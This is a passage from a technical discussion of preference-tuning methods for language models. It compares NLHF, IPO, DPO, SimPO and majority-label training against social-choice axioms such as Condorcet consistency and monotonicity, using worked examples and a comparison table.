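Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives up scoring responses on a fixed scale. It seeks the Nash equilibrium of the two-policy game described earlier for online IPO, with τ as the weight of the KL penalty. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, which satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ) / Z,

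where P(y beats π) is the chance that an annotator prefers y to a response drawn from π itself. This is IPO's formula with the model's own output as the sampling distribution. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) accordingly describes the online version of IPO as equivalent to Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues used.

As τ approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. If a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery picks it. In the five-voter profile with a uniform reference, NLHF gives response a the highest probability when τ is below about 0.43. At τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 64% for a, 31% for b and 5% for c. Every response keeps some probability for any positive τ, so there is no degenerate optimum.

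This gain on Condorcet winners doesn't extend to the full majority ranking. Once the winner has most of the probability, the order of the others depends on how often annotators prefer each one to the winner. Suppose two annotators rank a over b over c and one ranks c over a over b. The majority ranking is a, b, c. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference, NLHF gives a 84%, c 15% and b 1%, because one annotator prefers c to a and none prefers b to a.

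Unanimous preferences between rare responses also get little support. In the five-voter profile at τ = 0.01, a has more than 99.9% of the probability, and b is only about 0.5% more probable than c, although all five annotators prefer b. A reference model that gave c a tiny lead over b would reverse their order. The reversal would matter for an axiom about rankings but would hardly affect users, because they would almost never see either response.

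In 2026 Holliday and colleagues showed that NLHF's advantage comes with other failures. Moving a response up in one annotator's ranking can lower its probability, because the change alters the equilibrium opponent and may weaken a rival that was keeping another rival's probability low. They proved that with complete rankings NLHF avoids this failure at every profile and reference if and only if τ is at least 1/8. For arbitrary comparisons the bound is 3/8. Munos and colleagues reported results at τ = 0.008, below both bounds.

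The bound conflicts with the Condorcet guarantee, so no τ can guarantee both properties. In the earlier profile of 40 annotators, 52.5% prefer a to each rival and 97.5% prefer b to c. With a uniform reference, NLHF puts a first only if τ is below about 0.114, which is less than 1/8.

In CoVal, violations of monotonicity are fairly rare but not small. At τ = 0.01, they occur in about 5% of the profiles in which one annotator's change can move a probability by at least a percentage point. In one case with a uniform reference, moving a response up cut its probability from 73% to 53%. Holliday and colleagues found no violations at τ = 0.1.

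The order of training stages causes more trouble. When the annotators for a prompt were split into two groups and training used one group after the other, the result could depend on which group came first. About 18–21% of all CoVal profiles had such a split at τ = 0.01, and the median effect was at least 35 percentage points of probability. In one example, each order put nearly all the probability on a different response. The order doesn't affect DPO's result because its updates multiply. A developer who trains in stages would have reason to care more about order dependence than about monotonicity.

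### How the repairs compare

The table assumes complete rankings, equal comparison counts and exact optimisation. "Small β" means the policy passes once β is small enough to overcome the reference model's largest lead. For NLHF, the rewards are the policy's log-ratios to the reference model.

| Method | Pareto, rewards | Majority, rewards | Pareto, policy | Majority, policy | Finite optimum | Main cost |
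|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | Small β | No | Only if strongly connected | None |
| Majority labels | Yes | Yes | Small β | Yes | Not with a Condorcet winner | Size of majorities; reference influence |
| Smoothed majority labels | Yes | Yes | Small β | Small β | Yes | Size of majorities |
| Smoothed raw votes | Yes | No | Small β | No | Yes | Weaker response to clear preferences |
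| IPO | Yes | No | Small β | No | Yes | Weaker protection of unanimous preferences |
| Refreshed reference, same data | Yes | No | After enough rounds | No | As in DPO | Variety |
| SimPO | Yes | No | Yes, at equal lengths | No | As in DPO | Anchor to the reference |
| NLHF | Yes | Condorcet winner only, at small τ | Not guaranteed | Condorcet winner only, at small τ | Yes | Monotonicity; independence of stage order |

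### Whether majority consistency is the right goal

Smoothed majority labels do best in the table, but only if the majority axiom is worth satisfying. The axiom requires a response that 51% slightly prefer to every alternative to come first, even if the other 49% find it unacceptable. Borda scores reflect the breadth of support, which majority labels discard, as well as the direction of each majority. In the five-voter profile, b wins under Borda because everyone ranks it first or second, and a developer who wants to avoid serving many users badly might choose it.

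A different objection is that a language model need not pick a winner. Xiao and colleagues, who propose majority labels in the same paper, point out that if three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a model that always writes the first ignores the two people who prefer the second. They propose an axiom called preference matching, which requires the model to produce the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. With more than two responses, the ratio between any two responses' probabilities should match the ratio of votes on that pair, which is possible only when the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model.

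On that two-response example, ordinary DPO with a uniform reference gives the majority response a probability of exactly 60% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. Training on majority labels raises it to 100%, or to 90% at β = 1 if the labels are smoothed by 10%. Using majority labels therefore satisfies the majority axiom but does not preserve the 60% that ordinary DPO gives at β = 1.

Kim and colleagues add an argument from stability. When a population is almost evenly split, both RLHF and NLHF without regularisation put all their probability on the side with the slightest lead, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the output. Kim and colleagues instead want each response's probability to be at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. This requirement can conflict sharply with the majority axiom. If 45% rank a over c over b, 45% rank b over c over a, and 10% rank c first,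 then c is the Condorcet winner, preferred to each rival by 55%, but exact proportionality would produce it only 10% of the time.

Exact proportionality to first-place shares is also impossible to learn from pairwise votes. If half the population ranks a over b over c and half ranks c over b over a, every pair splits evenly, and a and c each have half the first places. Every pair also splits evenly if half ranks b over a over c and half ranks c over a over b, but then b and c each have half the first places. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the set of first-place shares that could explain the votes and choose a policy close to that set. Their method satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity, and an adjustable parameter moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner.

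A good reply to the Borda argument is that DPO's Borda order depends on which other responses were sampled, and developers rarely choose these with fairness in mind. In the five-voter profile, for example, b's lead depends on c. A majority ranking does not depend on other responses in this way. The majority axiom is therefore most attractive when the candidate responses are an accident of sampling, and least attractive when annotators compared a deliberately chosen list and the developer cares how strongly they disagreed.
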